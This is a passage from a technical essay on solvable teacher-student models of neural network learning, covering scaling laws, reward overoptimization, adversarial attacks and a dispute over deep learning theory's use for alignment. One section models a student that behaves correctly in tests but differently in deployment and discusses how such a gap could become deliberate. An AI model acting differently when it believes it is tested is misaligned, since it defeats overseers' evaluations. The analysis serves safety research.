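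The successes and failures above involve images, a tabular dataset and synthetic inputs, so they don't establish whether language-model features are Gaussian enough. Text probably clusters by topic and format, which is a reason to doubt that they are. Testing this would take little compute for experiments that train only a linear layer on frozen features, such as those of Yao and colleagues.

### Alignment results that depend on the assumption

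The contrast between careless and biased supervisors doesn't depend on Gaussian inputs. A biased supervisor's labels follow its own weight vector exactly, so a student that fits enough varied examples ends up with the same vector. Li and Cai's result that a student inherits the errors it can represent also holds in general, because it is a fact about projections.

The error rates depend more on the assumption of Gaussian inputs. The formula arccos(R)/π holds when the inputs have no preferred direction in the plane of the two weight vectors. If the inputs form two clusters and both decision boundaries run through the gap between them, a biased supervisor makes no errors. If many inputs lie between the boundaries, the supervisor makes more errors than the formula predicts.

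When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, early stopping helps a wide student network because it learns a linear target before it learns its supervisor's more complicated errors. Unequal variances among the input components can reverse this order. In the kernel example above, suppose the target is linear in the weak component and the supervisor's error is the product of the two leading components. The student then learns the error first, so if training stops early, it has learned more of the error than of the target.

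The assumption also hides a form of overoptimization. With Gaussian features, optimizing a partly correct linear reward never lowers the true reward, but with bounded features it can. Suppose an answer has 101 independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true reward gives the first feature a weight of 0.866 and each of the others 0.05. The learned reward gives the first feature 0.995 and each of the others −0.01, so it has the wrong sign on 100 minor features, but its overlap with the true reward is 0.81. The table shows the true reward when the policy maximizes the learned reward at a given KL divergence.

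| KL divergence | True reward, Gaussian features | True reward, features of ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.37 |
| 2.2 | 1.70 | 0.00 |
| 11.8 | 3.94 | −1.44 |

The first feature soon equals +1 in nearly every answer and cannot rise further. Further optimization then changes only the minor features, and it pushes all of them in the wrong direction. If the features are Gaussian, the first can grow without limit, so its gains always outweigh the losses from the minor ones. Both sets of features have the same mean and covariance, and a reward model trained by ridge regression would have nearly the same learning curve on either. A matched-moments test of the reward model alone would therefore miss the difference, so a developer who plans to optimize against the model should include the optimized policy in the test.

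## Checking predicted learning curves on language models

Language-model developers measure learning curves carefully, because they use them to decide how much data and computing power to give the next model. These curves are also a direct test for solvable models. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Over a wide range, the loss approximately follows

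loss = E + A/N^μ + B/T^ν,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens and E is the entropy of text, the part that no model can predict. Researchers call this a *neural scaling law*. Atanasov and colleagues trace this form to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who fitted all its constants, including the exponents, to trained models. A theory should derive the exponents.

### Learning modes from strongest to weakest

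Most solvable models of scaling split the target into many independent parts, called *modes*, and the student learns the strong modes before the weak ones. In linear regression, the modes are the principal components of the inputs, and the renormalized penalty κ is the cutoff between learned and unlearned modes.

Suppose mode k contributes k^(−1.3) to the target's mean square, and the student learns the first n modes from n examples. The remaining error is the sum of all later contributions, about n^(−0.3)/0.3. Doubling the data cuts the error by about 19%, since 2^(−0.3) is about 0.81, and halving the error takes about ten times as much data. The error is 11% of the target's mean square with 1,000 examples and 1.3% with a million.

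In this account, the loss follows a power law because the data follow one. Maloney, Roberts and Sully found in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that the loss levels off once the student reaches the end of the data's power law.

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses dynamical mean-field theory to add model size and training time. The student has access to only N random mixtures of the target's modes. The variance of mode k falls as k^(−b), and its contribution to the target falls as k^(−a). Gradient descent takes time proportional to k^b to learn mode k, so after time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) modes. The table shows the results for a = 1.3 and b = 1.5.

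| Scarce resource | Modes learned | Exponent of the error | Cut from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, n | n | a − 1 = 0.3 | 50% |
| Model size, N | N | a − 1 = 0.3 | 50% |
| Training time, t | t^(1/b) | (a − 1)/b = 0.2 | 37% |
| Compute, N·t, split optimally | – | (a − 1)/(1 + b) = 0.12 | 24% |

With ten times the compute, this developer should train for about 4 times as many steps and make the model 2.5 times as large. As b approaches 1, the best split between training steps and model size becomes equal. Bordelon and colleagues consider this consistent with the slight preference for longer training that Hoffmann and colleagues observed in language models.

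These exponents apply only to the resource in shortest supply. Increasing a plentiful resource moves the loss towards a level set by the scarce one. Atanasov and colleagues note that the gap between the loss and that level shrinks with an exponent of 1, whatever the data. Comparing exponents therefore requires knowing which resource was scarce in each experiment.

### How far the regression theory carries over

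The theory derives its exponents from a and b, which must be measured. Bordelon and colleagues measured them for residual networks that separate animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M. The networks' features before training gave a ≈ 1.15 and b ≈ 2.0, so the theory predicts that error falls with compute to the power −0.05. Networks with fixed features matched this prediction closely, but networks that learned features improved much faster.

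*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) extended the model to a student that can strengthen useful features during training. If the error falls with training time t as t^(−r) when features are fixed, and r is below 1, it falls as t^(−2r/(1+r)) with feature learning. For the CIFAR-5M values, this raises the exponent from 0.075 to 0.14. If r is above 1, feature learning leaves the exponent unchanged. Experiments with small networks on artificial functions and with convolutional networks on images supported this distinction, but the paper did not test language models.

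The evidence from language models is more about the mechanism of learning and the shape of the loss curve than about the exponents. *Spectral Reach* (2026) measured which modes were driving learning in Llama 2-style models trained on short stories. Larger models were learning from weaker modes, as the theory predicts. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derived a formula for the whole loss curve under any learning-rate schedule. It then fitted the formula's constants to loss curves from language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters and used the formula to predict such curves.

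*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) starts from Zipf's law, the power law for how often each token occurs in language. It derives how error depends on width for a model that has fixed random embeddings and predicts each token from the previous one. The predictions closely matched experiments on the text collections WikiText2 and OpenWebText. But a model that looks back only one token leaves out most of what a language model learns.

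### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) replaces the modes with context lengths. In their theory, more data lets a model use tokens from further back, and two properties of the text determine how much this helps.

The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A training set of P tokens gives the frequencies of token pairs with a sampling error of about 1/√P, which hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore use context up to a length of about P^(1/(2β)). The second is how much a longer context helps. With n previous tokens, the uncertainty about the next one exceeds its lowest possible value by about n^(−γ). Substituting the usable length for n gives an excess loss proportional to

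P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Cut in excess loss from doubling the data | Growth in usable context from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 12% | 3.7 times |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 9% | 3.4 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on TinyStories and WikiText, and LLaMA-style ones on TinyStories, with a separate model for each amount of data. The measured exponents matched the predictions within the error bars when fitted to up to 10 points of the TinyStories learning curve and to all 8 points of the WikiText curve. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling by γ and β, and for the GPT-2-style models they did. For the LLaMA-style model, the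 curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would imply an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, yet this model's overall loss still followed the original prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain this discrepancy.

The formula has no adjustable constants, but not all of its inputs can be measured from the text alone. Most long contexts occur only once, so counting cannot give the uncertainty after them. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of the models they had trained on the most data. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Still, a developer would need a well-trained model before using the formula.

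The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context the data make usable. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and fixed-feature methods. Their largest training sets made only a few tens of tokens of context usable. The researchers leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

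### Word embeddings, one concept at a time

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives each word a vector such that words which often occur near each other have similar vectors. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close approximation of its training. They replaced the loss with a polynomial and chose convenient weights for the word pairs. Training then fits the inner product of two words' vectors to

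M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / [(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)/2],

where P₁₂ is how often the two words occur together and P₁P₂ is how often they would do so by chance. M is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for a pair that occurs together three times as often as chance.

The modes are the eigenvectors of the matrix of all these values. From a small random start, the vectors pick up one mode after another, and the loss falls in steps. A mode with eigenvalue λ and initial size s appears after a time of about

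ln(λ/s)/λ.

For s = 0.0001, this is 9.2 when λ = 1 and 69 when λ = 0.1. Karkada and colleagues derived the random-start result by dropping terms that become small, and they expect that a full proof is possible.

The approximation and word2vec were both trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The first three modes corresponded to biography, government and geography. On a test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", the approximation scored 65.1% and word2vec 68.0%. The predicted growth of the modes also matched the experiment well. The theory therefore predicts what the model learns and when, which is a more detailed success than a correct exponent. But word2vec is a two-layer linear network that ignores word order, so this is still far from a result about transformers.

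### A one-third law from softmax

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derived a power-law learning curve without assuming a power law in the data. A language model's last layer produces a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. To give one token nearly all the probability, the model must score it much higher than the others.

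In their teacher-student model, both networks consist of this last layer alone, and the target nearly always favours one token strongly. The student soon finds roughly the right direction for its weights, and then mainly has to make them larger. Let s be the typical size of its scores. Most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two scores nearly tie, and the share of such inputs falls as 1/s. The loss therefore falls as 1/s and its slope as 1/s². Because s grows at a rate proportional to 1/s², it increases as the cube root of training time, and so

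excess loss ∝ τ^(−1/3),

where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. The law holds while s is large but still well below the target's own score size.

Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on published checkpoints of four Pythia models and of OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. After subtracting a constant fitted separately for each model, they found exponents close to 1/3 in both families. The Pythia curves also nearly coincided. This agreement only partly supports the derivation, because in the Pythia models the scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss continued to follow the same law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later decline in loss to rotation of the weights. Rotation also gave an exponent of 1/3 in their simulations, but they could not solve that case analytically.

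In regression with squared error, the exponent depends on a power law in the data. But when Liu and colleagues built power laws of various strengths into their target, the exponent stayed at 1/3. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalizes this into the hypothesis that details of data and architecture change the coefficients of scaling laws but not their exponents. If so, better data would give the same proportional improvement at every scale, rather than one that grows with scale.

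The text-based theory conflicts with this hypothesis, but the existing tests cannot settle the matter. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for their two texts differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. The two groups also used different methods. Liu and colleagues followed single training runs and subtracted a floor from the loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues varied the dataset size and compared their prediction with the slope of the total loss. The floor matters a great deal because a loss that follows an exact one-third law above a floor of 1.7 has a log-log slope of only 0.14 when the total loss is 3.0. A better test would train one architecture on texts with very different values of γ/(2β) and treat the floor the same way for all of them.

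### Equal loss, different behaviour

An overseer with a correct loss curve knows how well a model will predict text on average. Simon and colleagues say the emerging theory of deep learning is mainly about such coarse statistics. The loss adds up the errors from many skills, so different failures can produce the same total. In the example with strengths k^(−1.3), the 100th mode contributes as much to the target as 20 modes near the 1,000th. A student that lacks the 100th mode therefore has the same error as one that lacks those 20, even though they get different parts of the target wrong.

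A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes in a model's skills. Learning the 1,000th mode lowers the remaining error in this example by only 0.03%. A skill that depends on that mode can go from absent to complete without visibly changing the curve. A developer who correctly predicts the loss of a model ten times larger still doesn't know which skills it will have gained.

Some skills can get worse as the loss improves. Karkada and colleagues examined the difference between the vectors for related words, such as "went" and "going". Analogies work best when this difference is the same for every such pair. As their model learned more modes, the shared part of the difference at first became clearer, but later modes added mostly noise. Accuracy on analogies often stayed high because the words' vectors had also moved further apart and the right answer was still the nearest. The decline didn't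 show in the loss, and it wouldn't have shown in a benchmark that counts only right answers.

A lower loss does not imply better judgement, since correctly predicting a common misconception also lowers the loss. Even if developers delete the training passages that state an unwanted association, a model may still learn it. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why word embeddings can still complete an analogy after researchers remove from the training text every word pair that expresses the relation. The co-occurrences of the remaining words contain enough of the same structure. To find out whether a language model has a particular skill or association, an overseer therefore has to test for it directly and repeat the test as training continues.

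## Judging what an average-case result says about rare and deliberate failures

A low average error can hide a dangerous failure, just as a low average loss can hide a missing skill. Suppose a language model answers 100 million queries and fails on one in 10,000, or about 10,000 in total. The failures may be scattered over all kinds of queries, or they may include every query of one kind that makes up 0.01% of the total, such as questions about how to treat a rare poisoning. The generalization error is the same in both cases.

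Most solvable models assume something close to the harmless case. With Gaussian inputs, a perceptron whose overlap with the target is 0.99 errs on 4.5% of inputs, all of which lie between its own boundary and the target's. The target's weighted sum has an average absolute value of 0.09 on these inputs, compared with 0.80 over all inputs. Such a reward model therefore mostly misorders pairs of nearly equal value. This pattern follows from the choice of Gaussian inputs and is not evidence about real reward models.

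The high-dimensional limit guarantees that two students trained on different samples have nearly the same error, but they may still fail on different inputs.

### Two kinds of worst case

Classical learning theory aimed at guarantees by bounding the gap between training and test error for every function a network could learn. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts how a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues undermined this approach. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, in 1.5 to 3.5 times the usual training time. A bound that depends only on the network and the training method must also hold for random labels, where accuracy on new images is no better than chance, so it cannot explain why the same networks do well with correct labels.

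That history is a good reason to prefer typical-case calculations, as Simon and colleagues do. But the worst-case analysis that failed there was over tasks, while safety usually concerns the worst-case input for one network trained on one task. We can learn something about worst-case inputs from solvable models.

### When the inputs change

For least squares without a penalty, the effect of a new input distribution takes one formula. With more examples than dimensions (α > 1), label noise of variance s and the same principal directions before and after the change, the expected error on the new inputs is

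s/(α − 1) × the average over directions of (new variance / training variance).

With 1,000 dimensions, 2,000 examples and s = 0.1, the expected error is 0.1 if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment. If one direction instead has a variance of 0.0001 in training and 1 in deployment, while the other 999 keep a variance of 1, the expected error rises to 1.1. As at the double-descent peak, the student fitted noise with a large weight along a low-variance direction, and this weight produces large errors when inputs vary more along that direction in deployment.

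In this case, even the average over training sets is a poor guide to how one student will do. The extra error is the square of a single Gaussian number, so it varies widely between students. It is below 0.1 for about a quarter of them and above 3.8 for about one in twenty. A ridge penalty would prevent most of this extra error, but the student would then miss whatever part of the target lies along that direction.

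The modeller must specify the change before doing the calculation. The calculation can rank the changes that someone has thought of and identify directions in which the training data give little protection, but it cannot predict which changes will occur. The result is still an average, now over the new inputs.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, the developer trains the student on the worst such change to each example. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs. The calculation is manageable because the worst change is known exactly. If the attacker can move an input by a distance ε, the best attack moves it straight towards the student's boundary,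 which changes the student's weighted sum of the inputs by ε times the length of its weight vector. The loss on each example then depends on the original weighted sum and that length. This gives eight equations in eight unknowns, and their solution agrees well with simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

Tanner and colleagues split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the *boundary error*, the share of inputs that the student gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong. Adversarial training makes almost no difference when all features are alike and data are plentiful. When some features are easier to attack than others, it lowers the boundary error but can raise the ordinary error. Features unrelated to the target are an exception, because the student can learn to ignore them without losing accuracy.

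To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the target's sum has two equally important parts. One comes from a strong feature with standard deviation 1, and the other from a weak feature with standard deviation 0.1 and ten times the weight. The attacker can move an input by 0.1.

| Student | Ordinary error | Error under any attack | Error under attacks that leave the target's sum unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
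| Uses both features, exactly as the target does | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 25% | 29% | 29% |

The second student is safer by the usual measure in the third column. But the first student is identical to the target, so every successful attack on it also changes the right answer. This is also why Tanner and colleagues find that the error under attack never reaches zero, even with unlimited noiseless data. The usual measure makes more sense for photographs, where a tiny change rarely alters which animal is shown, than for Gaussian inputs, many of which lie close to the true boundary.

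Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, therefore count only *consistent* attacks, those that leave the target's sum unchanged. For Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction, an attacker who can change an input by a fraction f of its typical length can flip the student's answer on a share

2Φ(f·√d·√(1 − R²)) − 1

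of inputs, where d is the number of dimensions, R the overlap and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses f = 5% and R = 0.99, so the ordinary error is 4.5% in every row.

| Dimensions | Share of inputs an attacker can flip |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Higher input dimension helps the attacker because the student's small error lies along a specific direction. A random input has only a small component along that direction, but an attacker can change an input entirely along it.

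Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional students are vulnerable unless their overlap is perfect. This holds for a fixed overlap, but a better student is much harder to attack. The share of inputs open to attack, while small, is about 2.5·f·√d times the ordinary error. With 10,000 dimensions and f = 5%, a student that errs on one input in 10,000 is open to attack on about one in 800. For targets with continuous weights, even the best possible student's error falls only as 1/α, so the number of examples needed to hold the vulnerable share constant grows as d^1.5. If the weights are ±1, enough data can bring the overlap to exactly 1, and then no consistent attack exists.

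The method can handle some worst cases because a formula gives a linear student's worst input. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) extends these exact calculations to the course of training. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, and the input changes that matter, such as rewording a harmful request, do not correspond to a distance in any obvious way.

### Students that act, have goals or recognize tests

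Alignment research also covers failures that the student itself causes, not just those caused by an outside attacker. The standard set-up can barely represent failures the student causes, because its student receives inputs, gives outputs and changes only through the training rule.

Some models in earlier sections relax part of this. Rajaraman and Han's learner chooses its own inputs, and in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model each token affects the next choice. Neither student has a goal apart from the training signal, or information about whether someone is testing it. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether solvable models of deep, nonlinear networks can be usefully applied to reinforcement learning.

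A simple teacher-student model can represent a student that behaves differently in tests than in deployment. Let an extra input t be +1 in training and in every test, and −1 in deployment. The student's score is w·x + b + a·t, and the correct score is w\*·x. Suppose pretraining has left the student with w = w\*, a = 1 and b = 0, and a developer then fine-tunes a and b by gradient descent on correct scores. During training the score depends on a and b only through their sum, so each step changes both equally and their difference stays at 1. Fine-tuning ends at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The student now scores every test input correctly, but in deployment its score is still too low by 1, as it was before fine-tuning, and has the wrong sign on 34% of inputs.

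More labels of the same kind would not help, and no test with t = +1 could detect the problem. But the example assumes the dependence on t and does not show how a network would acquire it. The failure is also not deliberate. For it to be deliberate, the student's outputs would have to depend on the consequences it expects, such as retraining after a bad answer in a test. A modeller would have to specify the student's goal, its beliefs about tests and how its answers affect later training. The conclusion would probably depend more on those choices than on the high-dimensional calculation.

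### The dispute over the method's value

Simon and colleagues expect the solvable models to grow into a scientific theory of deep learning and want that theory to give AI safety rigorous foundations. They don't claim the theory will describe a model's goals or personality. They compare their field to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. They answer the objection that language models are far too complex by arguing that theories of small parts of the system are already useful, for example in choosing step sizes.

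Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, put more weight on internal structure. Two networks can perform equally well in training and compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently on new inputs. They argue that alignment therefore needs a theory of how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines generalization. Their main example comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. For a solution with average loss ℓ and complexity λ, the negative logarithm of its posterior weight after n examples is approximately

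n·ℓ + λ·log n.

A simple but misaligned solution can therefore have more posterior weight than an accurate, complex one even when n is large. If its loss is 0.001 higher per example and its λ is 10 lower, it has more weight until n reaches about 117,000. A loss difference this small would be easy to overlook on a learning curve.

Researchers disagree about how well this describes real training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves point out that gradient descent need not find the solutions with the highest posterior weight. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one critic expects that in networks with very many parameters, the terms the formula leaves out matter more than the ones it keeps, at the sample sizes where generalization happens. A defender replies that such expansions often work well outside their strict range and that the question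 has to be settled by experiment. In principle, one could do this in small networks by comparing the formula with the solutions that training finds.

*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, is harsher about usefulness. It calls the applications weak and sees no prospect that their theory will reveal the algorithm inside a particular network or serve as a tool for auditing one. A commenter there argues that sophisticated theories of learning have explained so little about leading models because a theory of data is missing. The reviewer replies that generalization also depends on the network and its training, and asks why a theory of data should do any better. Simon and colleagues want theories of both learning and data.

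In a discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on learning theory for AI safety, defends partial theories by analogy with early twentieth-century physics. Physicists could solve the hydrogen atom and knew several useful limits, but they could explain the sun only by combining and extending such results. The reviewer replies that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun consists of and where its energy comes from, while deep learning theory has only rudimentary counterparts to either. As a warning, the reviewer cites Lord Kelvin, who put the sun's age at about 20 million years, far too low, because nobody yet knew about nuclear energy. More work with the same physics would not have corrected the figure. A solvable model of oversight that leaves out shared human biases could go wrong in the same way.

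A few days later the reviewer partly withdrew the criticism. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* credits work on very wide networks with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. The main practical result of that work is μP, the method for carrying step sizes from small to large networks, which the reviewer does not consider relevant to safety in itself.

The case for using the method in alignment thus still rests mostly on what it might lead to. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares today's AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent accidents. Greenspan describes a more specific plan, a research programme in which Vaintrob leads the work on learning theory. Theorists predict what structure a network should learn, other researchers build tools to find it, and both groups check their results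 on artificial data whose true structure they know. This would be a fair test of the claim that physics can help with auditing, because the researchers could see whether the tools failed. Even if the tools worked on artificial data, they might not work on a language model.

### A checklist for a new result

1. Which assumption carries the conclusion? Change the assumptions one at a time and recalculate, as in the comparison of careless and biased supervisors.
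2. Does the result survive real features? Run the matched-moments test on them, and include the outputs of any policy that will be optimized against the model.
3. Does a rival mechanism predict the same curve? If so, look for a point where the predictions differ, such as where the decline in quality ends in overoptimization.
4. Could the language-model test have failed? If the researchers fitted the constants to the same curve, they tested only its shape. If they trained just a linear layer, they could not have observed a student stuck at a random start.
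5. Is the quantity an average, and over what? If 30,000 random queries produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. But a kind of query that makes up 0.01% of traffic appears only about three times in such a sample. Showing that the model fails on fewer than 1% of those takes about 300 queries of that kind, all answered correctly.
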